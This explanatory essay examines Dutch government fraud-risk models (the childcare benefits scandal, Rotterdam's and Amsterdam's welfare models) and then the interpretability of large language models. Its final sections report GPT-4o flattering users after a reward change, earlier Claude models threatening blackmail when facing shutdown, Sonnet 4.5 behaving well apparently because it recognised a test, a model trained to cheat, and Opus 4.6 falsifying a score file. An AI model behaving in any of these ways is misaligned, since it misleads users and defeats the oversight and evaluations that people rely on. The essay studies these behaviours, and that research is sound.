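The regulator objected that the nationality indicator counted against foreigners who could qualify for the benefit exactly as it counted against people who had no right to it. This objection has nothing to do with the model's ability to learn. Nationality is relevant to the benefit, because foreigners qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality can qualify, and so can someone from outside the EU with a valid residence permit.

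The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggested a single indicator combining nationality with registration and residence status, which would have predicted entitlement better and depended less on nationality. The office had never used such an indicator. The regulator therefore found the existing one unnecessary, and also discriminatory. Anyone who knew the eligibility rules could have raised this objection as soon as nationality went on the list of inputs.

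Amnesty International goes further than the regulator and describes the model's use of nationality as ethnic profiling. The regulator could not establish that the office had aimed to distinguish people by race or ethnic origin, or that it could have foreseen this effect. Amnesty argues that nationality can be part of ethnicity under international human rights law. It also sees the use of nationality as an indicator as a sign that the model's developers or users thought people of some nationalities were more likely to commit fraud.

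That inference is weak if it rests on the model alone, because a developer can feed every available field into a training procedure without having a view about any of them. But staff also searched by nationality on their own initiative. After a tip about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they requested data on all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. They recorded in their notes that they found no link between nationality and abuse. These searches support Amnesty's view of the office better than the model does, because staff had to decide to make them.

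In April 2022 the Ministerie van Financiën sent parliament its own analysis of the model, which found that single people, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those selected for manual review. The ministry also stressed that nobody reached the highest risk category by scoring high on only one indicator. This defence is weaker than it seems, because nine points can decide the outcome for someone already near the threshold, as in the Polish mother's case. But over-representation alone does not prove that the model was wrong about these groups. Judging that requires knowing how many errors officials found per check in each group, preferably in a random sample.

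### What a mistake cost

The model influenced which families officials checked, while the law and the office's policies determined what happened when a family's paperwork contained a mistake. According to Amnesty International, a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parents' own contribution was enough for the office to reclaim all the benefits a family had received.

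The rules hit poor families hardest. Suppose two families each spend €8,000 a year on childcare. The state reimburses 96 per cent (€7,680) for the family with the lowest income and 33.3 per cent (€2,664) for the family with a high income. Both forget to sign the contract, and the office reclaims everything, so the poorer family owes nearly three times as much. If officials had also labelled a family as fraudsters and it owed more than €3,000, the office assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the family repay in instalments. Only the poorer family in this example owes enough for that to happen.

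The office also had an incentive to find such mistakes. Amnesty, citing the parliamentary inquiry into the scandal, reports that the office had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its new detection methods. This rewarded staff for reclaiming money whether or not the accusation was correct.

Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer. The model's secrecy can explain only part of this. A case worker who had not seen the scorecard could not tell a mother why the software had selected her, but he had her file and could have told her that a signature was missing.

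Rough arithmetic also suggests that the model did not select most of the parents affected by the scandal. If it selected 100 applications a month from the beginning of 2013 until July 2020, it made about 9,000 selections. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Even if each selection was a different family and the office wronged all of them, they would make up little more than a fifth of that number. The share could be higher if many more applications scored above 0.8 in some months.

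Many families came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies. A special team looked for people who organised fraud, and it often treated an agency's customers as a group. The tax authorities told the regulator that this team sometimes looked up the model's risk scores to add to a tip, but did not use them to choose cases. The finance ministry later hired PricewaterhouseCoopers to investigate whether officials had used the model for more than selecting applications for review. The firm delivered its report in May 2023 (Ministerie van Financiën, 2023).

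Amnesty itself describes risk profiling as one of many mistakes. The parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, also covered rigid readings of the law, obstruction and the failure to listen to people who raised the alarm. Four government advisory bodies had warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble, so officials could have predicted the worst effects without knowing anything about the model.

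Choosing 100 families a month at random instead of using the model would have led to the same ruinous repayments under the same rules, but spread more evenly over the population. If the rules had been milder, few foreign parents would have lost their homes, though using the model would still have unfairly given them more than their share of delays and paperwork.

### Resignation, a fine and compensation

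The committee published its report in December 2020. The cabinet resigned in January 2021 and later admitted that the tax authorities had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality. The Ministerie van Financiën (2021) told parliament that the tax office had already stopped using the model in July 2020, the month of the regulator's report.

The regulator fined the finance minister, who was legally responsible for the tax authorities, €2.75 million, according to the trade publication Computable. The fine covered both the model and the records of second nationalities, which the office should have deleted in January 2014 but kept for years.

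The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent officials had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 19,000 parents had received at least that much. Amnesty criticised the scheme for not compensating people for discrimination, and expected some families to wait years for their money. They were probably still waiting in May 2025, when the finance ministry still had a state secretary for redress and benefits ("Herstel en Toeslagen").

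That month the state secretary, Palmen-Schlangen (2025), wrote to parliament about a newer selection model before the office put it into permanent use. She assured members that its criteria prevent the office from selecting some groups more often unfairly or without an objective explanation, and that the criteria appear to work. A first test for such differences needs only a list of the people selected and some facts about them, so the office could have run one on the old model from its first month.

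## Welfare fraud models opened to inspection in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

The tax office's scorecards were short enough to read, but officials withheld them from the affected families. During the same years, Rotterdam used a far more complicated model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate, and the city later gave journalists nearly everything they needed to analyze it. Amsterdam spent several years developing a model that people could read, tested it for bias, and dropped it after a live trial in 2023.

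### How Rotterdam built its model

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare, and the city re-examines some of their cases each year. In August 2016 it started a project to pick these cases with machine learning, and hired the consultancy Accenture and a local university of applied sciences to help. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the project team's own draft report, explains that computers could find patterns in past cases that a person would not recognise. The team therefore deliberately gave up some understanding of how the system worked, hoping for better predictions.

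The model had to predict whether someone was receiving more money than the law allowed, whatever the reason. A forgotten form counted the same as a hidden salary, because the records did not always show whether people had acted on purpose.

An early version of the team's model wrongly learned that people who lived outside Rotterdam, in places such as Breda or Suriname, broke the rules considerably more often. The city would never have granted benefits to someone with an address in Suriname. These addresses were in the files because investigators had discovered where people really lived and corrected their records. The team noticed the error because the rule made no sense, and warned that other fields could contain similar errors that were harder to spot. It then reconstructed what the city had known about each person just before the investigation and trained the model on that.

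In a 2017 pilot, about 40 per cent of the high scorers whom officials investigated lost their benefit or had to repay money, compared with 30 per cent of a control group. The city ended the benefits of 22 per cent of the 151 high scorers and 9 per cent of the control group. The team expected to save about €2 million a year if officials chose 3,000 cases this way.

The city used the model until 2021 and retrained it every year. *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (Bouchallikh, Bromet and Knops, 2021) contains two MPs' questions about the model and the national government's answers. The city denied that the algorithm was self-learning, because a person always carried out the training, although nobody wrote the resulting rules.

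### What the journalists obtained

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years sending freedom of information requests to governments across Europe. It contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam handed over its model. The city first released the code that trained the model, a list of inputs with their relative importance, its own evaluations and a handbook for data scientists. It released the trained model after months of negotiation.

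Rotterdam refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and instead sent charts of each input. The charts came in a web file whose source code contained the actual records, without names or postcodes. The city said this should not have happened and asked the journalists to delete the data. The journalists decided to keep it for the analysis and delete it after publication.

The model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the results of many decision trees. Each tree uses up to nine yes-or-no questions about a person to produce a number. Training builds the trees one after another, so that each corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees, with up to 4,500 questions in all, and scaled the trees' total to a risk score between 0 and 1.

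Rotterdam's model used 315 inputs. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a reprint of Lighthouse's article with WIRED, counts 54 that came from caseworkers' personal judgements, such as whether someone's clothes suited a job application. The training data covered 12,707 people the city had already investigated, about half of whom had broken a rule.

A single decision tree is easy to follow. But a tree that splits first on sex may then use data about children for women and data about how well they speak Dutch for men, so the same fact can raise one person's score and lower another's. The model has 500 such trees, and even an expert can't tell from reading them what it does with a given input.

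### Changing one characteristic at a time

The journalists got around this by running the model. To test the effect of sex, they made two copies of the training data and listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other. They scored both copies, then compared the average scores and the number of people above the line that marked the top 10 per cent of scores in the original data. Nothing else had changed, so any difference had to come from sex.

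The women's real scores were on average 0.01 higher than the men's, but changing only sex produced a gap of almost 0.02. Comparing the real scores would have understated the effect by about half, because other differences between the men and women in the data partly offset it.

The journalists repeated this for all 315 inputs. They could not change some inputs alone because, for example, a parent must have at least one child. They found more than 130 such rules in the code and data. To check their results, they also ran the tests on artificial records that resembled the real ones, and mostly got similar results.

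| Change, with everything else equal | Effect |
|---|---|
| Oldest to youngest age tested | Average score rises from 0.45 to 0.559 |
| Good to poor Dutch, across about 20 inputs | 2.22 times as likely to be above the line |
| Man to woman | 1.25 times as likely |
| Single Dutch man to migrant mother | More than 5 times as likely |

Age had by far the largest effect of any single input, but this effect was based on very little evidence. The training data included 52 people under 27, whereas about 880 would have matched the city's welfare population.

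The journalists also invented people and tracked their rise on the city's risk list, where 30,000 is the highest risk and everyone above 27,000 may face an investigation. They began with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and turned him step by step into Sara, a single mother who struggles to pay her bills.

| Change | Places moved | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Typical man | | 16,815 |
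| Becomes a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Is single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Has trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

Sara is 242 places short of the danger zone until the last change, which adds her money problems and moves her into it. The city could have produced a case explanation like this for every person it called in.

The positions are approximate, because Rotterdam did not release everyone's scores and Lighthouse simulated 30,000 scores from the average and spread that the city provided. In the middle of such a list, many people have nearly the same score, so a small rise moves someone past thousands of others. How far each change moves someone also depends on the order of the changes, because the model combines the inputs. If Sara's money problems had come first, they might have moved her more or fewer than 1,959 places.

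### What access could not settle

Lighthouse learned a good deal about the model's design that the city did not know. One input recorded a person's language as a number, and about half the people had a 0. The city didn't know what the 0 meant, although people with that code were over-represented among the high scores. Another input recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes went into a fraud model.

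The journalists only partly recovered an understanding of the model's mechanism. They learned whether each input raised or lowered scores on average and tried some combinations, but 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs and far more groups of three or more.

They could not check whether the high scores were right, because the city withheld the results of past investigations. Even those results might have reflected whom officials had chosen to investigate, because the city had selected many of the people in the training data through anonymous tips and themed checks, such as checks of all men in one neighbourhood.

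According to the city's internal documents, the model was 50 per cent better than random selection, which is roughly in line with the pilot. Random checks found some irregularity in about 21 per cent of recipients, so a 50 per cent improvement would mean about 32 per cent. About two thirds of the people the model picked would therefore have done nothing wrong. Investigators went into some of these people's homes, where they went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, looked at the evaluation in these documents and called the model "essentially random guessing", which is a little harsh given that it did better than chance.

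### What Rotterdam already knew

The city's code included a test for whether the model flagged people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status too often. According to the city, nobody ran it. Staff did run similar tests and found that some groups were over-represented. They changed the selection of inputs four times and kept using the model.

Rotterdam's internal auditors had approved of the city's precautions against bias, noting that nationality was not an input. The city's court of audit disagreed in April 2021. According to Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, nobody could trace how the city had made its ethical choices, and people called in for a re-examination could not see what part the algorithm had played. The court also warned that the input for low literacy could act as a proxy for ethnic origin. Within days, the trade union federation FNV and a civil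 rights group wrote to the city council, asking it to stop profiling people until it was clear whether this could be lawful (FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021)).

That same year, the councillor Richard Moti still insisted that there was no bias in the algorithm's inputs or outputs. The city suspended the model later in 2021, and told Lighthouse that it had done so because its own tests had found bias it could not remove. The auditors' criticism probably also influenced the decision. The journalists' work appeared in 2023, too late to affect it.

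Rotterdam's staff did examine their model, unlike the Dutch tax office for most of the scandal, but they kept using it for several years after finding bias. The model's complexity explains little of this delay, since staff had found the bias without having to understand the 500 trees. Rotterdam still deserves credit for opening the model to inspection, and when its court of audit returned to the subject, the criticism was much milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI*.

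### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019, knowing how badly the national benefits system had gone wrong. The model was meant to take over caseworkers' screening of new welfare applications and pass the doubtful ones to investigators. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw made the whole attempt public in June 2025, with the city's help.

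The model was an explainable boosting machine. This type of model learns a separate curve for each input, which gives the points for every possible value, and adds up the points (it can also include curves for pairs of inputs). Without such pairs, the calculation is

s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

risk score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

where b is a starting value and each f is the curve for one input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an applicant starts at −0.4, gets 0.5 for having many registered addresses, 0.4 for her assets and −0.2 for an earlier benefit, and nothing for the rest. Her total is 0.3 and her risk score 0.57. Amsterdam's limit was 0.56, so the model flags her. Without the points for addresses, her score would be 0.45. A caseworker could read this off a sheet of paper, and nobody would need to run thousands of altered records.

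Smart Check had only 15 inputs. The city left out age, sex and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but in March 2022 a council that represents welfare recipients asked the city to stop, arguing that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and that the experiment was disproportionate.

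### Testing for bias, and correcting it

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then checked the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* includes these figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
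| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of applicants flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share flagged among those who did not merit investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated applicants without Dutch nationality worse by every measure except the last, the share of flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that staff believed about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the others merited investigation (13.70 ÷ 25.86 gives the 53 per cent of Dutch applicants who did not). When groups differ like this, an imperfect model generally can't treat them equally on all these measures at once. If it flags fewer non-Dutch applicants, those it still flags will tend to be the clearest cases, so its flags will be wrong about them even less often.

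Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly. It did this by reweighting the training data. Suppose 40 of 100 past Western cases and 60 of 100 past non-Western cases merited investigation. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have 50 cases that merited investigation. The other 60 Western cases then count as 0.83 each and the other 40 non-Western cases as 1.25, so these also come to 50 per group. In the reweighted data, nationality no longer predicts whether a case merited investigation, and inputs correlated with nationality are less useful to the model.

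Before the correction, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Afterwards, it wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. The city also applied the same test to its caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still be unfair to migrant women. Lighthouse found a similar problem for parents. The first model was already more likely to flag them wrongly, and the reweighting made this bias worse. The city told the journalists that it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

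### The pilot of 2023

From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, though it was meant to flag fewer, and was no better at finding the applications that needed attention. It was also 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, although it had favoured women and Dutch applicants in the first tests.

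The model predictably flagged too many people. More than half of its training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on such a high proportion overestimates how many people merit investigation. Lighthouse thinks the city could have fixed this by raising the threshold above 0.56.

Nobody has explained why the bias reversed, although everyone involved could read the model. Its curves show how many points an applicant gets for having four addresses, but not who will apply. If most of the honest applicants with four addresses were men in one year and women in the next, the same curve would harm men in the first year and women in the second. The city admitted that the judgement of "worth investigating" was subjective, so it may also have shifted.

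Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, or 22 per cent more women than men. Random variation alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. The same 22 per cent would be stronger evidence of a real bias if the model had wrongly flagged far more people.

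Accounts differ on whether the pilot properly compared the model with caseworkers. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of MIT Technology Review's article, says a person also reviewed each application. If so, the city could have learned much more from the pilot than it seems to have.

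In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months of testing, but admitted that the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate.

### Readable models, better tests or no scores

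In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that governments should not use models like Rotterdam's. Explaining such a model usually means building a simpler one that imitates it. The imitation must sometimes be wrong about the original, because a perfect imitation could replace it. Rudin also disputed that opaque models are more accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts about people. She pointed to a list of three rules, using only age, sex and earlier offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system used in American courts.

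Her objection to imitations doesn't apply to Lighthouse's tests, which ran the original model. But those tests cover only the changes someone thought to try, whereas a readable model shows all of its rules. A readable model may have caught fewer cases, since Rotterdam's team had tried single decision trees and ordinary regression and found that different techniques gave very different results. But the complicated model found 40 cases per hundred checks, compared with 30 in its control group, so a
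 readable one would not have lost many.

An advisory committee convened by the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit took a position close to Rudin's. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) conclude that cities may profile welfare recipients under strict conditions, but that methods as complex as Rotterdam's cannot meet the duty to explain a selection. They would allow inputs such as missed appointments, forbid sex, postcode, literacy and number of children, and keep some random checks to prevent feedback loops. But they accept age, the input with the largest effect in Rotterdam. Age may be a legitimate criterion, but a readable model would have had the same shortage of data on young people, because the training data included only 52 of them.

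Amsterdam met most of these conditions and still failed, which suggests that readability is worth having but does little to help predict a model's effects. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, concludes that cities need more trial and error, and asks why they hold software to a higher standard than caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, makes a similar point about stopping it, since the city went back to a process that its own test had found biased. Amsterdam promised a report on that human bias but has postponed it several times.

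De Zwart thinks the project was wrong however well the city tested it, because past data cannot show what a particular citizen will do. He would prefer an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Many recipients seem to share his distrust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which offering recipients a right of appeal raised their trust in such systems only slightly, and they still fundamentally rejected them.

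Rotterdam's pilot gives a rough idea of what would happen if a city selected people for checks at random instead of by score. In 1,000 checks, the model would find about 400 cases and random selection about 300. Random selection would therefore put about 700 people through a needless check instead of 600, but it would spread the checks over everyone on welfare rather than concentrating them on young people, mothers and people with poor Dutch. A city could reasonably accept missing 100 more cases in return for that wider spread, and it could decide this without understanding the model.

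Readable models also help only if people can get access to them. When the digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) asked municipalities about their algorithms, all but two missed the legal deadline for answering. Most of the algorithms it asked about are used to detect rule-breaking, and many are still fairly simple sets of rules taken from legislation.

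## Large language models and how far their behaviour can be explained

Large language models are far harder to understand than any of the welfare models, and their developers retrain them partly on what users like. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, caused the chatbot to flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chatbot also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as tailoring answers to the quirks of the people who rate them, without improving the answers.

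### How user ratings entered training

GPT-4o's weights stay the same during a conversation and change only when OpenAI retrains the model. Retraining introduced the flattery. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, staff take a model already trained on a large amount of text, train it on examples of ideal answers and then use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Staff choose the signals and decide how much each one counts, as Facebook's staff did with the point values for its feed.

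The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals that favour agreement give them 0.5 and 0.9. Two separate changes each move a fifth of the total weight from the main signal to the agreeable ones. (All the numbers are invented.)

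| Changes made | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Either one | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Staff who tested either change alone would find the frank answer still ahead. With both changes, training starts to reward flattery.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't say how much each change contributed. To find out, it would have to train versions of the model that each leave out one change. Twitter could have used the same kind of experiment to learn which part of its ranking favoured conservatives.

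### What the tests had measured

The update had passed most of OpenAI's checks. The model did well on fixed sets of test questions, including those on its behaviour. A small group of users tried it before release and seemed to like it. But the company judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably earn more of them in a trial, whether or not its answers are better.

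The safety tests that could stop a release mostly looked for harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a chatbot that was too agreeable to ordinary ones. The only warning came from staff who spend time talking to each new model. Some said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers than to these impressions and released the update.

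The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and users' feedback had convinced staff that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because they still had the old weights, they could restore it without knowing what had changed inside the model.

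OpenAI had failed to predict how its mix of rewards would affect the model. It could probably have found out, because its published guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Other researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. Yet the release process included no test for sycophancy. The rival explanation, that the developer did not look, fits this case fairly well. However, OpenAI withdrew the update within days, whereas Facebook's management spent years weighing fixes against engagement.

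Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, made-up facts and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the trial figures look good. Volunteers would be able to try some updates early, and the company would announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could reduce flattery, but a system that aims at long-term satisfaction can also succeed by changing what its users want, as some of the simulated recommenders did.

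### What developers say they do not understand

OpenAI could have caught the flattery without understanding how GPT-4o works internally. In the same month, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers would soon need that understanding too. He writes that when a model summarises a financial document, its developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level," why it chooses certain words over others. He also cites his colleague Chris Olah, who says that developers grow these systems more than they build them.

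Amodei is describing a lack of mechanism understanding, which often prevents case explanation as well. He calls it "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which is a little strong, given that Minsky and Weizenbaum complained decades earlier about programs nobody understood. Amodei himself lists other things that people understand in principle but not in detail, such as economies, snowflakes and the development of the brain. Unlike these, language models are products that companies build and sell to customers such as banks.

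Amodei's best argument concerns the limits of testing. Testers can find flattery because a flattering chatbot also flatters during tests, but a model with a tendency to deceive might behave well whenever it is tested. He compares testing such a model to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, because the answer may be of some use but nobody should rely on it. He wants developers to be able to examine a model as a doctor examines a patient with an MRI scan. He said he would bet strongly on reaching this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The company also hopes to profit from this research by selling models to industries that need explanations, which is a reason to treat its optimism with some care.

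### Tracing a computation

Neurons are the small units that make up each layer of a neural network. Studying them individually rarely works in language models, because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and most neurons respond to many unrelated words and ideas. Researchers therefore look for features, which are combinations of neurons that are active together and stand for something a person can recognise. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean that the company had found at most about 3 per cent of them.

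A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced some of the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. They first trained a substitute for part of the model that replaces its neurons with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each prompt, they added corrections wherever the substitute's internal activity differed from the original's. They then drew a graph of how strongly each feature had raised or lowered the activity of others, removed the weak links and grouped similar features by hand.

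In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It might have memorised the answer as a phrase or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". There was also a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both the direct and the two-step route at the same time.

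The graph came from the substitute, so it was still only a hypothesis about the real model. Cynthia Rudin's objection to explaining a black box with an imitation applies here, though it mostly did not apply to Rotterdam's model. The researchers partly addressed this objection by testing the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, it output "Sacramento". The step through Texas therefore affected the answer.

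Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That share is hard to interpret, since they chose the prompts and decided what counted as satisfying. They write that even in the successful cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanism. The method also takes as given how the model's attention moves information from one word to another, so a graph can show that information about Dallas arrived at the end of the sentence but not why the model moved it there. They thought that the method, used as a safety check, would be quite likely to miss a dangerous computation.

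They produced partial case explanations, each covering a single sentence. This is more than Amodei's remarks might suggest, but it is far from understanding the model.

### Words the model might write

A newer method works on the original model without a substitute, and is much cheaper to use. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of rates of change. At each layer, a model holds a long list of numbers for each word, h. The researchers measured how a small change in h alters the model's final layer, both at that word and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

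J = average of (change in final layer ÷ change in h)

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the table the model uses to turn its final layer into a score for every word, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words that h would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later. The list uses an average because in a single sentence almost any activity might happen to lead to a certain word.

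The lists often contain words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives the example of a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answers "8", and "spider" appears in the list partway through. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the model answered "6". In another test, a single edit replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to match, which suggests that many parts of the model read from the same place.

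These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model still wrote fluently and classified the tone of a text about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero.

Anthropic has applied the lens to the problem that worried Amodei, a model that behaves well only when it is being tested. In one test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and finds evidence that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened to blackmail him. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed those patterns and others like them, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Although the suppression may have disturbed the model in other ways, the result suggests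 that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it treated the scenario as a test, which nobody could have learned from its answers.

The researchers also examined a model that others had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tasks. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" ranked near the top as it began to answer. These words often ranked near the top, even on requests where the answers looked unremarkable, but almost never did in a model without that training. This is encouraging, but the researchers could choose suitable words because they knew what was wrong with the model, and nobody would know which words to count if the fault were unknown.

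It can also be hard to tell what a word on the list means. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic found that the model had edited a score file when asked to improve a system's performance score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures. Anthropic takes this as a sign of intent. It may be, but the word would also describe what was happening to the data.

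### What the lens misses

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method can identify only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection", a type of attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words. The method's word lists also don't show how the words are related. If a list contained "user", "test" and "deceive", a reader could not tell who was deceiving whom. In roughly the first third of the model's layers the lists are mostly noise, and even in later layers some make no sense to the researchers.

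A more serious gap is that much of what a model does bypasses these patterns. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. A bad habit reinforced often enough in training might run just as automatically and never show up in the lens. The researchers therefore don't claim that watching these patterns is enough to monitor a model. They also don't know what determines which concepts appear in the patterns.

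Outside researchers have begun to check the work. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public, according to a collection of comments that Anthropic invited. Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, describes its own small reproduction in *J-Space*. Neither could apply the lens to Claude, because that requires access to its weights. In the same collection, the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues call the discovery an important step for interpretability (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They also point out that the roughly 25 concepts active at a time overlap considerably, and that later analyses found only about six coherent ideas among them.

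By mid-2026, researchers could sometimes learn a good deal about a computation that GPT-4o's developers would have had no means of inspecting a few years earlier, but they could not rule anything out. A developer has a reason to investigate if the lens shows "fraud", but the model may still be committing fraud when the lens doesn't show it.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Reading this text is much easier than studying the models' internal activity. It looks like a case explanation, but it may be no more accurate than the bird software's remarks about black cheek patches.

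Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered "95". Inside the model, one group of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that it must end in 5, and the model combined the two. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is how people learn to add at school, and how they describe addition in the texts that models learn from. The model had learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another, and nothing in training had forced the two to match. Dehaene and Naccache note that people also invent explanations for their own behaviour.

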